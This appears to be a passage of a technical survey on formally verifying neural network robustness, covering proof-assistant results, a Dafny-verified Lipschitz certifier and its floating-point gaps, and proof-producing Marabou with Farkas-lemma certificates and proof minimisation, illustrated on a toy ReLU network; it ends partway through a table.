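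Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, use Isabelle to prove a theorem about what networks can express. For any continuous function f on an interval and any tolerance ε, some network with one input and one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons stays within ε of f over the whole interval. Their proof builds the network by placing neurons at evenly spaced points and setting each output weight to the change in f between neighbouring points. A verifier can't handle this theorem because it claims that a suitable network exists for every f.

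If f changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, the theorem also implies that the network's output changes by at most L times that distance plus 2ε. This gives a robustness bound without any analysis of the weights. The bound applies only to a network built by this construction or otherwise known to stay within ε of f, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Brucker and Stell's library contains a more widely applicable result, that ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. The pen-and-paper proof takes one line, because |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| is never more than |a − b|. The library's part on Lipschitz continuity takes up about 55 pages in print, but it doesn't have to be redone for each new network. Much of it proves basic facts about the new matrix type, such as the triangle inequality.

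Stell (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*, proves Lipschitz continuity for whole networks in Isabelle. The standard argument multiplies together the limits on how much each layer can magnify a change. With ℓ∞ distance, that limit is 3 for each layer of the toy network, which gives 9 for the whole network. A limit of 9 would allow y to rise from −1.5 at the centre to 3 at the edge of the square, so it is too weak to prove the claim. The exact limit of 5 does prove it, but finding that limit requires looking at how the two layers interact. The standard argument gives a looser limit because it assumes that the worst cases in both layers coincide.

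The Coq work of Aleksandrov and Völlinger keeps all the detail. They define a transformation that turns any feed-forward network with piecewise linear activations into a single piecewise linear function, and they prove it correct for every such network. For the toy network, the result has four pieces:

0, −2·x1 − x2, 2·x2 − 2·x1 and x2 − 4·x1,

each valid in its own region of the plane. This reduces a robustness claim to linear arithmetic on each piece. On a larger network, however, the number of pieces can double with every neuron, so a theorem that covers all networks may still be impractical to apply to most of them.

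### Why trained weights are a problem

Mathematicians usually prove something about a complicated object by finding a pattern in it. Desmartin and colleagues tried this with a small convolutional network that sorts 9×9 drawings of faces into "happy" and "sad". They wanted to prove that the network classifies every drawing that meets a written definition of a smile as "happy". This kind of claim is hard to express in a verifier because the planned proof depended on what the hidden layers detect, and VNN-LIB offered no way to refer to hidden neurons, as Cordeiro and colleagues noted in early 2025.

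Desmartin and colleagues hoped to find filters that resembled the diagonal lines at the corners of a smile. The trained network classified all the drawings correctly, but its filters looked different and were hard to interpret. A recognisable pattern appeared only in a later layer.

The plan also needed a lemma about the last layer, that "happy" scores higher than "sad" whenever the features with large values all carry more weight for "happy". This isn't always true. For example, if two features have values 3 and 1, the "happy" weights are 1 and 0, and the "sad" weights are 0 and 10, then "happy" scores 3 and "sad" scores 10. Desmartin and colleagues found two special cases in which the lemma holds. One requires every feature to be 0 or 1, and the other requires every weight to be 0 or 1, along with some further conditions. In the second case, Imandra could prove the lemma automatically only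 for vectors with up to eight entries within its limit of 300 seconds.

Ordinary training doesn't aim for weights that satisfy such conditions. For a typical trained network, the theorem has to include every weight, and the proof becomes a long calculation. A person can contribute little beyond choosing a good method of calculation.

### How far automation helps

One reply is that proof assistants can automate the calculation. CheckINN shows the promise and limits of this approach. Imandra determined without help whether an integer version of the face classifier met four definitions of robustness for two drawings, taking 89 to 117 seconds each. For both drawings, it proved that the outputs change only slightly and found a counterexample to the claim that the class stays the same.

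These claims were easy to check, however. If every pixel must be 0 or 1, as in the input check that Desmartin and colleagues suggest, their radius of 1 allows at most one pixel to change. That leaves 82 drawings, including the original, and running the network on all of them would settle each claim in far less time.

They also tried ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks with 300 ReLU neurons. To avoid doubling the cases, they stopped Imandra from expanding the definition of ReLU and gave it two rules instead: ReLU(z) = z if z ≥ 0, and ReLU(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0. Imandra applies a rule only after it has worked out the sign of z. The full networks were still too large, so they had to prune them to 10% of their original size.

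On the pruned networks with real-valued weights, Imandra found counterexamples in about a hundred cases and produced only three proofs. Reluplex had proved the "clear of conflict" property for 41 of the original networks. Imandra found counterexamples to it for 20 of the pruned networks and proved it for none. Pruning apparently changed the networks enough to break the property, so these results can't be applied to the originals.

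These experiments used Imandra's general-purpose automation, and Desmartin and colleagues expect methods designed for networks to do better. Stell's thesis moves in this direction by proving in Isabelle that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds on a network's outputs, so checking a particular network no longer requires a split on each neuron. If the bounds are too loose, the method divides the input region into smaller pieces, which becomes as impractical with many inputs as it does in a solver.

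AI agents already automate large proofs in F* and could write more of these proofs. The proof assistant would still have to check them, and a proof that splits on every undecided neuron is too long to check. So an AI system would need to find good bounds, as network verifiers do.

Automation therefore helps most when a person proves that a method for computing bounds is sound and a program then applies the method to each network. A proof assistant is suited to the general proof, but much less to the calculation for each network, because that calculation is long and repetitive and would run faster as compiled code.

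## Programs proved correct once that then certify many inputs

A checking program can be proved correct once, so that every input it certifies is robust. It can then check any number of inputs on any network of the right kind, without a new proof for each network. The program reads the weights as data and they don't appear in the proof, so the human work doesn't grow with the network.

Tobler and colleagues wrote such a program in Dafny, where programmers attach conditions to their code and an SMT solver helps to prove them. They put the effort of verifying a program at about ten times that of writing it, so they avoided complicated algorithms. Their check on each input takes only a few subtractions, multiplications and comparisons per class.

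The design comes from a 2021 paper by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson on "globally robust" networks. A slow calculation, done once per network, bounds how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. For each input, a quick test then compares that bound with the network's outputs.

### The theorem about the certifier

The certifier measures distance in ℓ2. A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin over a rival class is the winning score minus the rival's score. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes this margin by at most L·d. Then no change of size ε can overturn a margin greater than L·ε, so the certifier tests whether

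winning score − rival score > L·ε

for every rival class. The number L is a margin Lipschitz bound, and there is one for each pair of classes.

The Dafny method that runs this test receives the scores, ε and a table of the bounds L. It doesn't receive the input or the network. Tobler and colleagues proved that whenever it returns "true", the following holds:

for every network N and input v: if N(v) equals the given scores, and the table contains valid bounds for N, then every input within ε of v gets the same class as v.

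Another theorem guarantees that the calculated bounds are valid. Together they cover every network of the right kind.

A person has to read the short definitions of "network" and "robust", because Dafny cannot check that they are the right ones. A network is defined as a list of matrices whose sizes fit together, and applying it means multiplying by each matrix in turn, with a ReLU after every matrix except the last. The definition leaves out biases, convolutions and other activation functions, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that use them. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add. A bias adds the same constant for every input, so it doesn't affect how fast the scores change.

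### Bounding each layer with Gram iteration

The operator norm of a matrix is the most that multiplying by it can lengthen a vector, as a factor. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the same bound holds for a layer that includes a ReLU. The product of the norms of all layers except the last bounds how far the last hidden layer can move relative to the change in the input. The margin between two classes depends on the difference between their rows in the final matrix, so the last factor is the ℓ2 length of that difference.

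The Dafny code calculates this product in a loop that works backwards from the output. Dafny verifies that after every pass, the current number is a valid bound for the layers covered so far.

The norms must be approximated. The usual algorithm, the power method, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small, and the certifier could accept inputs that aren't robust. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM n times, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes the square root of that norm n times in succession.

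Two facts explain why the result is never too small, and Tobler and colleagues assumed both in Dafny without proving them:

- The operator norm of MᵀM is the square of the operator norm of M.
- The operator norm of a matrix is never larger than its Frobenius norm.

They also assumed the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which they needed for the last layer. All three assumptions are textbook results, so the main risk is a mistake in writing them down.

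The first layer of the toy network has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and its spectral norm is about 2.303. Its Frobenius norm is √7, or about 2.65. One round of Gram iteration gives a matrix with the rows (5, 1) and (1, 2) and an estimate of 2.36 for the spectral norm, and a second round gives 2.306. The power method, started from (1, 0), gives 2.236 and then 2.296, both too small.

The extra rounds matter much more in deep networks, because the errors multiply across layers. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 on networks like these. The product over all the layers is at least 10,000 times too large, so the certifier could not certify any inputs.

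At run time, Dafny represents real numbers as exact fractions, and repeated multiplication would soon make their numerators and denominators enormous. The program therefore rescales the matrix after each round, truncates its entries to 16 decimal places, and adds an upper bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which starts above the root and approaches it without going below.

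### The toy network

The toy network assigns class A when y is below 1.5. In terms of scores, class A gets 1.5 and class B gets y, so the margin at the centre (0.5, 0.5), where y = −1.5, is 3. (The constant 1.5 acts as a bias, so the Dafny program would need the small extension described above.)

The first layer contributes a factor of 2.303. The output is 2·f2 − f1, and the length of (−1, 2) is √5, or about 2.236. The Lipschitz bound is therefore

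L = 2.303 × 2.236 ≈ 5.15,

and the certified radius is 3/5.15, or about 0.58. But the claim concerns the whole square [0,1]×[0,1], and its corners are 0.71 from the centre. The certifier can't prove the claim this way.

The claim is still true, and an exact Lipschitz bound could prove it. The network is steepest where y = x2 − 4·x1, with a slope of √17, or about 4.12. That gives a radius of 0.73, enough to include the corners. The product of norms is too large because it combines the worst cases of both layers as if they coincided, but finding the exact constant is NP-hard.

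Running the test at several centres also works here. If the square is cut into quarters, each quarter's corners are 0.354 from its centre, so the margin there must exceed 1.82. Three of the quarters pass, but the top-left one has a margin of only 1.75. When that quarter is cut into four, all four pieces pass, so seven successful tests prove the claim for the whole square. This method is impractical for images because they have far too many dimensions.

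### Results on images

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with the 2021 method, which rewards small Lipschitz bounds. They calculated the bounds on a laptop and ran the certifier on 10,000 test images for each network. In the table, "certified" is the share of images that passed the certifier's test, and "certified and correct" leaves out images the network misclassified.

| Images | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ε (ℓ2) | Time for bounds | Certified | Certified and correct |
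|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 layers of 128 | 216,000 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 min | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 256, then 11 layers of 128 | 399,000 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 min | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512, 256, then 6 layers of 128 | 1.8 million | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

Each test takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing the data, regardless of the network's size. The 19 hours for CIFAR-10 come to 7 seconds per image over the whole test set, and further images would add almost no time. This approach handles networks thousands of times larger than the Isabelle network with hand-written robustness proofs, which had about 130 parameters.

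On MNIST, the certifier proved 95.74% of the images robust at this radius, close to the 95.76% reported by the older unverified certifier. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust. The CIFAR-10 results are less satisfactory. The certifier proved 46.1% of the test images robust, and Murray's attacks showed that at least 33.4% are not, so about a fifth remain undecided. The network is also inaccurate. For CIFAR-10 at this radius, the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite is 78.1% certified and correct, more than twice their own figure, but it comes from a more advanced kind of network that their certifier doesn't support.

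The radii are also small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.141 lets an attacker change one colour value by up to 36 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only 0.0025, which is less than one step.

### Three flaws in the unverified certifier

Leino and colleagues had released their own certifier with a proof on paper but no proof about its code. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make it certify inputs that are not robust.

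One bug was in the power method, which rescales its vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. When the weights are very small, the length can be well below 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks at every step and the calculated norm is too low. An attacker can cause this without changing what a network does, by repeatedly halving the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubling those in the last. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary MNIST network. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, five times the radius in the table. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

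The final test also had a bug. The code excluded the winning class from the comparison by setting its entry to minus infinity, but it did the same to any class tied with the winner. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, and the certifier accepted the output at any radius, even though a tie is the least robust output possible. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all-zero scores for each of their three networks, and the old certifier accepted them.

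The third flaw came from rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the calculated Lipschitz bounds became 0, so the certifier accepted every output at every radius. For the same two-weight network, the Dafny program returned a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹², far above the true value of 2 × 10⁻³⁸, because Heron's method started at 1 and stopped once its steps were smaller than 10⁻¹¹. This error is safe because overestimating a Lipschitz bound can only make a certifier reject more outputs.

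The Dafny proof rules out all three. Any one of them would have made verification of the old code fail. The power method would have been a problem even without the bug, because it approaches the norm from below.

### Rounding inside the network

The certifier uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in its own arithmetic, but the theorem also assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, and deployed networks use floating point. A Lipschitz bound is usually larger than it needs to be, and the excess might be enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray, one of the Dafny certifier's developers, tested whether it is.

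For each of the three networks, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs in which the Dafny certifier accepts one input at a radius that includes the other, but the 32-bit network gives the two different classes. These radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. At the radii in the table, a search found no ordinary 8-bit images that refute a certificate.

Murray then altered the networks by adding a bias of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.1 and subtracting it again gives 0.125. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and 9,549 images were certified at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within that radius that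 the network classified differently. The same was true of 370 certified CIFAR-10 images, or 7.9%. These examples don't contradict the Dafny theorem, which excludes biases and assumes exact arithmetic. But they show what could go wrong if someone added biases to the specification and kept the assumption of exact arithmetic.

A larger L can't solve this. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz bound holds for the floating-point network. Murray's solution keeps the bound for the exact network and adds two error terms. Let x be the chosen input and x′ any input within ε of it. Then

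rounded margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E′

exact margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x − L·ε

exact margin at x ≥ rounded margin at x − E.

The certifier therefore accepts x only if its rounded margin is greater than L·ε + E + E′. The same E′ has to cover every x′ in the region. Murray calculates both error terms layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most roughly its operator norm and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its inputs. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

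The new check accepted none of the known counterexamples. The share of MNIST images certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%, and the share of Fashion-MNIST images from 83.65% to 82.16%. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself tightened the error terms and raised the share to 32.95%. CIFAR-10 lost more because its images have many values that are large relative to ε, so rounding errors use up more of the margin. Network size doesn't explain the drop, since a handwriting network with the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 one lost only 1.2 percentage points.

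Murray also replaced exact fractions with 64-bit numbers in the slowest part of the norm calculation and bounded the rounding error there. This change and a rearrangement that made the matrices smaller together cut the time for CIFAR-10 to 19.5 seconds.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified, unlike the Dafny certifier's code. Because it applies this theory, the program accounts for rounding in the network, which the Dafny certifier does not. In Murray's tests, the program reproduced the Dafny certifier's results on the three networks. AI tools helped to write both the proofs and the program, and Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorems. If AI can do most of the proving, larger certifiers may become practical to verify.

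In Murray's comparison with ERAN, the incomplete verifier mentioned earlier, which method certified more images depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, 41% of all test images were both classified correctly and certified by ERAN's linear bounds, with rounding ignored, compared with 36% for the Lipschitz test. On Fashion-MNIST, the Lipschitz test reached 80% and ERAN 49%, even though ERAN had the easier task of checking an ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball. All of these networks were trained to favour small Lipschitz bounds, so the results wouldn't carry over to ordinary ones.

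### TorchLean

A certifier can also use the bounds that network verifiers use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for writing, running and verifying networks in Lean. It addresses a gap in the usual workflow, where developers train a network in PyTorch, export it to ONNX and send that file to a verifier. If a conversion changes the network, the verifier's result applies to the changed network rather than the one the developers trained.

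TorchLean represents a network as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and uses only the results of earlier nodes. A single Lean definition specifies what the graph computes, and the same graph can run on exact real numbers, floating-point numbers, intervals or linear bounds. George and colleagues proved that translating a program into a graph preserves its results, but only for a restricted class of programs.

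George and colleagues also proved interval arithmetic sound for a set of supported operations, meaning that if the input lies in the given box, the value at every node lies in the interval calculated for it. The proof goes through the graph in order. Once the intervals for a node's inputs are known to be correct, a lemma about its operation shows that its own interval is correct. For the toy network over the square, this theorem covers the bound y ≤ 2, which was too weak to prove the claim. TorchLean also has linear bounds like CROWN's, which would give y ≤ 1 − 3·x1 and prove it. George and colleagues proved the rules for ReLU and some other operations, but not for everything the framework can run.

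Good linear bounds often depend on a long search for the best slopes. TorchLean can leave this to an outside program and then replay its result. The outside program supplies a certificate with an interval and linear bounds for each node, plus the slope it chose for each undecided ReLU. Lean recalculates the bounds node by node and compares them with the certificate. For the toy network, it would accept y ≤ 1 − 3·x1 but reject a certificate claiming y ≤ 0.5. It accepts a fixed phase for a neuron only if the neuron's interval already implies that phase. A certificate may also divide the input region into parts, in which case the checker has to confirm that the parts cover the whole region. (Checkers for Marabou's UNSAT verdicts use a different kind of evidence, based on Farkas's lemma about linear inequalities.)

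George and colleagues tried 30 queries about MNIST networks in the competition's format:

| Source of the bounds | Claims proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, intervals | 0 | 6.1 s |
| Lean, linear bounds | 6 | 22.6 s |
| Lean, linear bounds with imported slopes | 6 | 14.2 s |
| Outside program (α-CROWN) on a CPU | 13 | 8.4 s |
| Outside program (α-CROWN) on a GPU | 13 | 7.7 s |

The 13 verdicts come from the outside program. George and colleagues count a verdict as a TorchLean result only after Lean has replayed it, and they don't report how many of the 13 Lean replayed successfully. Importing only the slopes saved time but proved nothing new. George and colleagues suggest that further progress needs better bounds on the hidden neurons, or case splits.

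Another test used a linear classifier for 8×8 images of digits. Lean certified 318 of 360 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, in an average of 0.03 milliseconds each. The classifier has no hidden layer, so the test shows that the replay works from end to end but not how well it would work on a deep network.

### What "Lean-verified" means

George and colleagues describe the six claims in the MNIST test as "Lean-verified", which means less here than it suggests. When Lean accepts an ordinary theorem, its kernel, a small program that checks proofs, has confirmed every step. The Lean proof about the toy network in the previous section was checked this way.

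The MNIST replay instead ran as a compiled program using Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers. Lean passes operations on these numbers to outside code, so its kernel has no definition of them and can't work out even a simple sum without an extra assumption. For the six claims, the program calculated bounds and reported "safe", but the kernel never checked a theorem stating that these particular networks are robust.

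The appendix is more precise. It uses "proved" for a theorem in Lean and "checked" for a result from a program written in Lean, so the six claims are checked. A checked result is still better evidence than a verdict from an ordinary solver, because some of the program's rules have proofs. But the trusted base includes Lean's compiler, the floating-point code, and the Python script that converts the ONNX network and the VNN-LIB property for Lean. The conversion problem that TorchLean addresses therefore remains for imported networks.

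Rounding creates a gap between the proved rules and the program. If the exact upper bound on an output is 1 + 10⁻¹⁷, a 64-bit floating-point number stores it as 1, which is too low. This error is harmless for the toy claim, where the bound is 1 and the threshold is 1.5. Rounding could matter for a claim with almost no margin, or for networks like Murray's, in which huge values cancel.

The Dafny certifier avoids this problem by computing with exact fractions, so its proof covers the arithmetic it performs. TorchLean instead models 32-bit floating point bit by bit in Lean. George and colleagues proved that intervals built on this model, with the endpoints rounded outwards, contain the exact results of the basic operations. Computing with this model is slow. In a separate experiment on a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean with this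 arithmetic.

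## Solver verdicts that come with a checkable proof

Even when a solver is too complicated to verify, people can check its individual answers. They can confirm a SAT verdict by running the network on the counterexample. For an UNSAT verdict, the solver has to record why each part of its search failed, in a form that a much simpler program can check, because running the same solver again would repeat any mistake. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and knew of no earlier network verifier that had it.

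### The Farkas lemma

Once a solver has fixed enough phases, it can often reach a contradiction from linear constraints alone. Write the equations as A·v = 0, where v lists all the variables and each row of A is one equation. Every variable also has a lower and an upper limit. In the version that Isac and colleagues use, the Farkas lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

- Some v within the limits satisfies A·v = 0.
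- There is a vector w, with one number per equation, such that w·A·v is negative for every v within the limits.

The expression w·A·v is the sum of the equations' left sides, each multiplied by its number in w. For a solution, every left side is 0, so the sum is 0. If some w makes the sum always negative, there is no solution. The lemma also guarantees that such a w exists whenever there is no solution, and the simplex algorithm can construct it while it runs. Desmartin and colleagues call this w a contradiction vector.

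Checking w takes only simple arithmetic. The total has the form c₁·v₁ + … + cₙ·vₙ, which is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. If that largest value is negative, the constraints have no solution.

Any w that passes this test is a valid proof, however the solver found it, so the solver can compute w in floating point. A rounding error in w matters only if it raises the largest value to 0 or above, which makes the check fail.

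### The toy claim as a proof tree

The negated claim about the toy network asks for an input in the square with y ≥ 1.5. Its equations are

2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0

−x1 + x2 − z2 = 0

−f1 + 2·f2 − y = 0.

Since z1 is never negative in the square, f1 = z1. The other neuron can be in either phase.

If z2 ≥ 0, then f2 = z2. The vector (−1, 2, 1) gives

−(2·x1 + x2 − z1) + 2·(−x1 + x2 − z2) + (−f1 + 2·f2 − y) = x2 − 4·x1 − y,

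because z1 cancels f1 and z2 cancels f2. With x2 at most 1, x1 at least 0 and y at least 1.5, this is at most −0.5. But it should equal 0.

If z2 ≤ 0, then f2 = 0. The vector (0, 0, 1) selects the third equation, which becomes −f1 − y = 0. Its left side is at most −1.5, so this case has no solution either, and the robustness claim holds.

Marabou stores such an argument as a proof tree. The root is the query, each inner node splits one ReLU into its two phases, and each leaf contains a contradiction vector. The tree for the toy claim has one split and two leaves. A checker first confirms that the root matches the query. It then goes down each branch, adding the constraints for each phase. At every split it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, and at every leaf it does the calculation above. It never chooses a neuron to split on or searches for a vector,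 and its arithmetic needs no division.

One query can have many proof trees, and a solver won't necessarily produce the smallest. Desmartin and colleagues print a tree for their own query, in which y is between 4 and 5. The tree splits on f2's neuron unnecessarily. Since f2 is at most 1 and f1 is at least 0, the vector (0, 0, 1) already gives at most 2 − 4 = −2 at the root.

### Bounds tightened through a ReLU

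Marabou avoids many splits by tightening the limits on variables, so a proof must also justify the new limits. If a limit follows from the equations, a vector can justify it. A run can tighten limits many thousands of times, so storing a separate proof for each new limit would use too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, which justify its current lower and upper limits in terms of the initial limits.

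For example, the earlier derivation of x2 ≥ 0.75 in the toy query first tightened the limits on f2 and z2. Once the neuron is active, the vector for x2 combines these steps into x2 = x1 + (f1 + y)/2, which needs only the original limits on x1, f1 and y.

Other limits depend on how ReLU works, and no combination of the equations can justify them. The proof records each of these as a lemma, which contains a starting limit, a vector that justifies it, and the new limit that follows by a ReLU rule. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Desmartin and colleagues list eight, several of which use an auxiliary variable a = f − z, a neuron's output minus its input. This variable is never negative, and it is 0 when the neuron is active. Under one rule, any upper limit on f is also an upper limit on z. Under another, if f has a positive lower limit, then a = 0.

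A lemma can replace the split in the toy proof. The third equation gives f2 ≥ 0.75, so a2 = 0 by the rule about positive outputs. Now add the equations f1 − z1 − a1 = 0 and f2 − z2 − a2 = 0 to the other three. The vector (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) gives

x2 − 4·x1 − y − a1 + 2·a2,

which is at most −0.5 because a1 is at least 0 and a2 is 0. The tree is now a single node with one lemma and one contradiction vector. It doesn't even use the fact that z1 is never negative, since a1 ≥ 0 holds in both phases.

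### Marabou's proofs for the aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. Together, the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or nearly 13,000 per proof. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof took 66.5% less time than solving the query.

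The 5.7% seems to cover only the record-keeping. The experiments ran without any of Marabou's bound-tightening procedures that could not yet produce proofs, and this may have slowed the search. Marabou also simplifies each query before the search begins, and the proofs don't cover that step, so anyone relying on a proof must trust the simplification.

The checker rejected 77 leaves from 16 of the queries. The vector stored at a rejected leaf fails to prove the robustness claim, but the claim may still be true. Isac and colleagues gave each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which found each one UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right even though some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding.

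General-purpose solvers do badly on whole networks, as Z3 did on these networks in the Reluplex tests. A leaf is much easier because the splits above it have fixed many phases. Isac and colleagues suggest using a network verifier for most of the search and a precise SMT solver for the few pieces that need it. If the SMT solver produces proofs, its proof can replace the faulty vector in the tree.

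The checker in these experiments was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could make rounding errors. These are very unlikely to matter when the largest value at a leaf is −0.5, but a value of −10⁻¹² could be negative only because of rounding.

### A checker with proofs of its own

Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, which calculates with exact real numbers. Imandra is a programming language as well as a prover, so their theorems are about the code that runs. In their 2024 paper, a version of which appeared at the Interactive Theorem Proving conference in 2025, they proved that:

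- if the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution;
- every solution of a query satisfies the constraints of at least one of the two branches of a split;
- all eight ReLU rules are correct, which Imandra proved automatically.

They needed only the half of the Farkas lemma that the checker relies on, that a contradiction vector rules out solutions. The other half, that such a vector exists whenever there is no solution, affects whether a solver can always find a proof, but not whether the proofs the checker accepts are correct.

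The 2024 paper does not prove that the original query is UNSAT whenever the checker accepts a whole tree, and leaves that theorem for future work. It proves the parts the theorem needs, but those proofs don't rule out a mistake in the code that connects the parts, such as passing the wrong limits from a node to its branches.

Exact checking was also very slow. On 90 UNSAT queries about a small robot controller, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Marabou had found the answers in less than a second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the checkers to data structures they chose to make proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible without giving up exact arithmetic.

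### Removing lemmas that a proof doesn't need

Smaller proofs would help any checker. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, observed that Marabou stores every lemma it finds, although many play no part in the final contradiction. Their method works backwards from each leaf, using the signs of the coefficients to identify which limits the check uses. If one of those limits came from a lemma, the method keeps that lemma and examines its vector in the same way. It deletes every lemma it never reaches.

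In the toy query, Marabou could also derive a lemma that a1 = 0, because z1 is never negative. The contradiction contains −a1, so it uses only the lower limit of a1, which was 0 from the start. The method can delete the lemma because it tightens only the upper limit.

A further step removes lemmas that a leaf doesn't need, using the distance between the leaf's largest value and 0. Suppose the value is −2 and one lemma lowered it by 1. Without that lemma the value would be −1, which is still negative, so the leaf doesn't need it. The method removes the lemmas with the smallest effects first and stops before the value can become positive. This leaves the fewest possible lemmas for that one vector, though not always for the whole proof.

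The table shows average results for this method on six benchmarks. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Change in solving time | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 302,021 | 52,890 | +10.7% | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | +6.9% | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
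| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 8,820 | +23.9% | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,853 | −1.9% | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | +5.4% | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,119 | +1.7% | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Checking a proof can take longer than solving the query. For CORA, checking originally took 1,633 seconds on average, while Marabou solved the queries in 1,278. Exact checking would be far slower. If the Imandra checker's slowdown were the same for ACAS Xu, checking an average proof would take about 39 hours before minimisation and nearly five hours after it.

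Memory was often the first limit. An ACAS Xu network needs about 600 equations, so storing 300,000 vectors in full as 64-bit numbers would take about 1.5 gigabytes. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original method proved 82 claims and ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Deleting unused lemmas alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of claims proved to 107, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

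Proof-producing Marabou is still much slower than the fastest verifiers and settles fewer queries. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP tasks within 20 seconds each. With minimisation, Marabou settled 818 safeNLP queries in up to two and a half hours each and ran out of memory on 208. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since Marabou ran on a single processor with 2 gigabytes of memory. The largest network in these experiments was the CORA digit classifier, with about 575,000 parameters. The proof-producing version scaled reasonably well on only four competition benchmarks, and Isac, Refaeli and colleagues included all of them.

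### Why proofs can grow exponentially

Minimisation removes lemmas from a proof but keeps every leaf, because each leaf is a separate case that needs its own contradiction. Splitting on n neurons produces up to 2^n leaves, and tighter bounds don't remove this worst case.

A better proof format may not remove it either. Verification is NP-complete, so every SAT verdict has short evidence. If every UNSAT verdict also had a polynomial-size proof checkable in polynomial time, then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. Whether the two classes are equal is a major open problem. But this argument concerns the hardest queries, and many practical ones have short proofs.

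One way to get a smaller proof is to prove the claim about a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining Marabou with the verifier CORA. CORA can remove neurons whose values have similar bounds and replace their effect on the next layer with an interval that covers it. The smaller network then outputs a range instead of a single value. A complete proof needs a Marabou proof tree for the smaller network and a separate proof, built layer by layer, that its range always contains the original network's output.

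In the toy network, f2 lies between 0 and 1 over the square. Removing it gives y = −f1 + p, where p can be anything from 0 to 2. This shows that y is below 4 without any split. It can't show that y is below 1.5, because at (0, 0) the smaller network allows y = 2, while the real output there is 0. The method would then restore some detail and try again. Elboher and colleagues describe their proposal as work in progress and had not yet implemented or tested it.

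### Certificates made of fractions

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses a different form of the Farkas lemma, in which all constraints are inequalities. A certificate gives each inequality a non-negative rational multiplier. When the checker adds the multiplied inequalities, the variables must cancel exactly and leave a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −1.

This format also allows the triangle that relaxes a ReLU, so it can prove the toy claim without a split or a lemma:

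| Multiplier | Inequality | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
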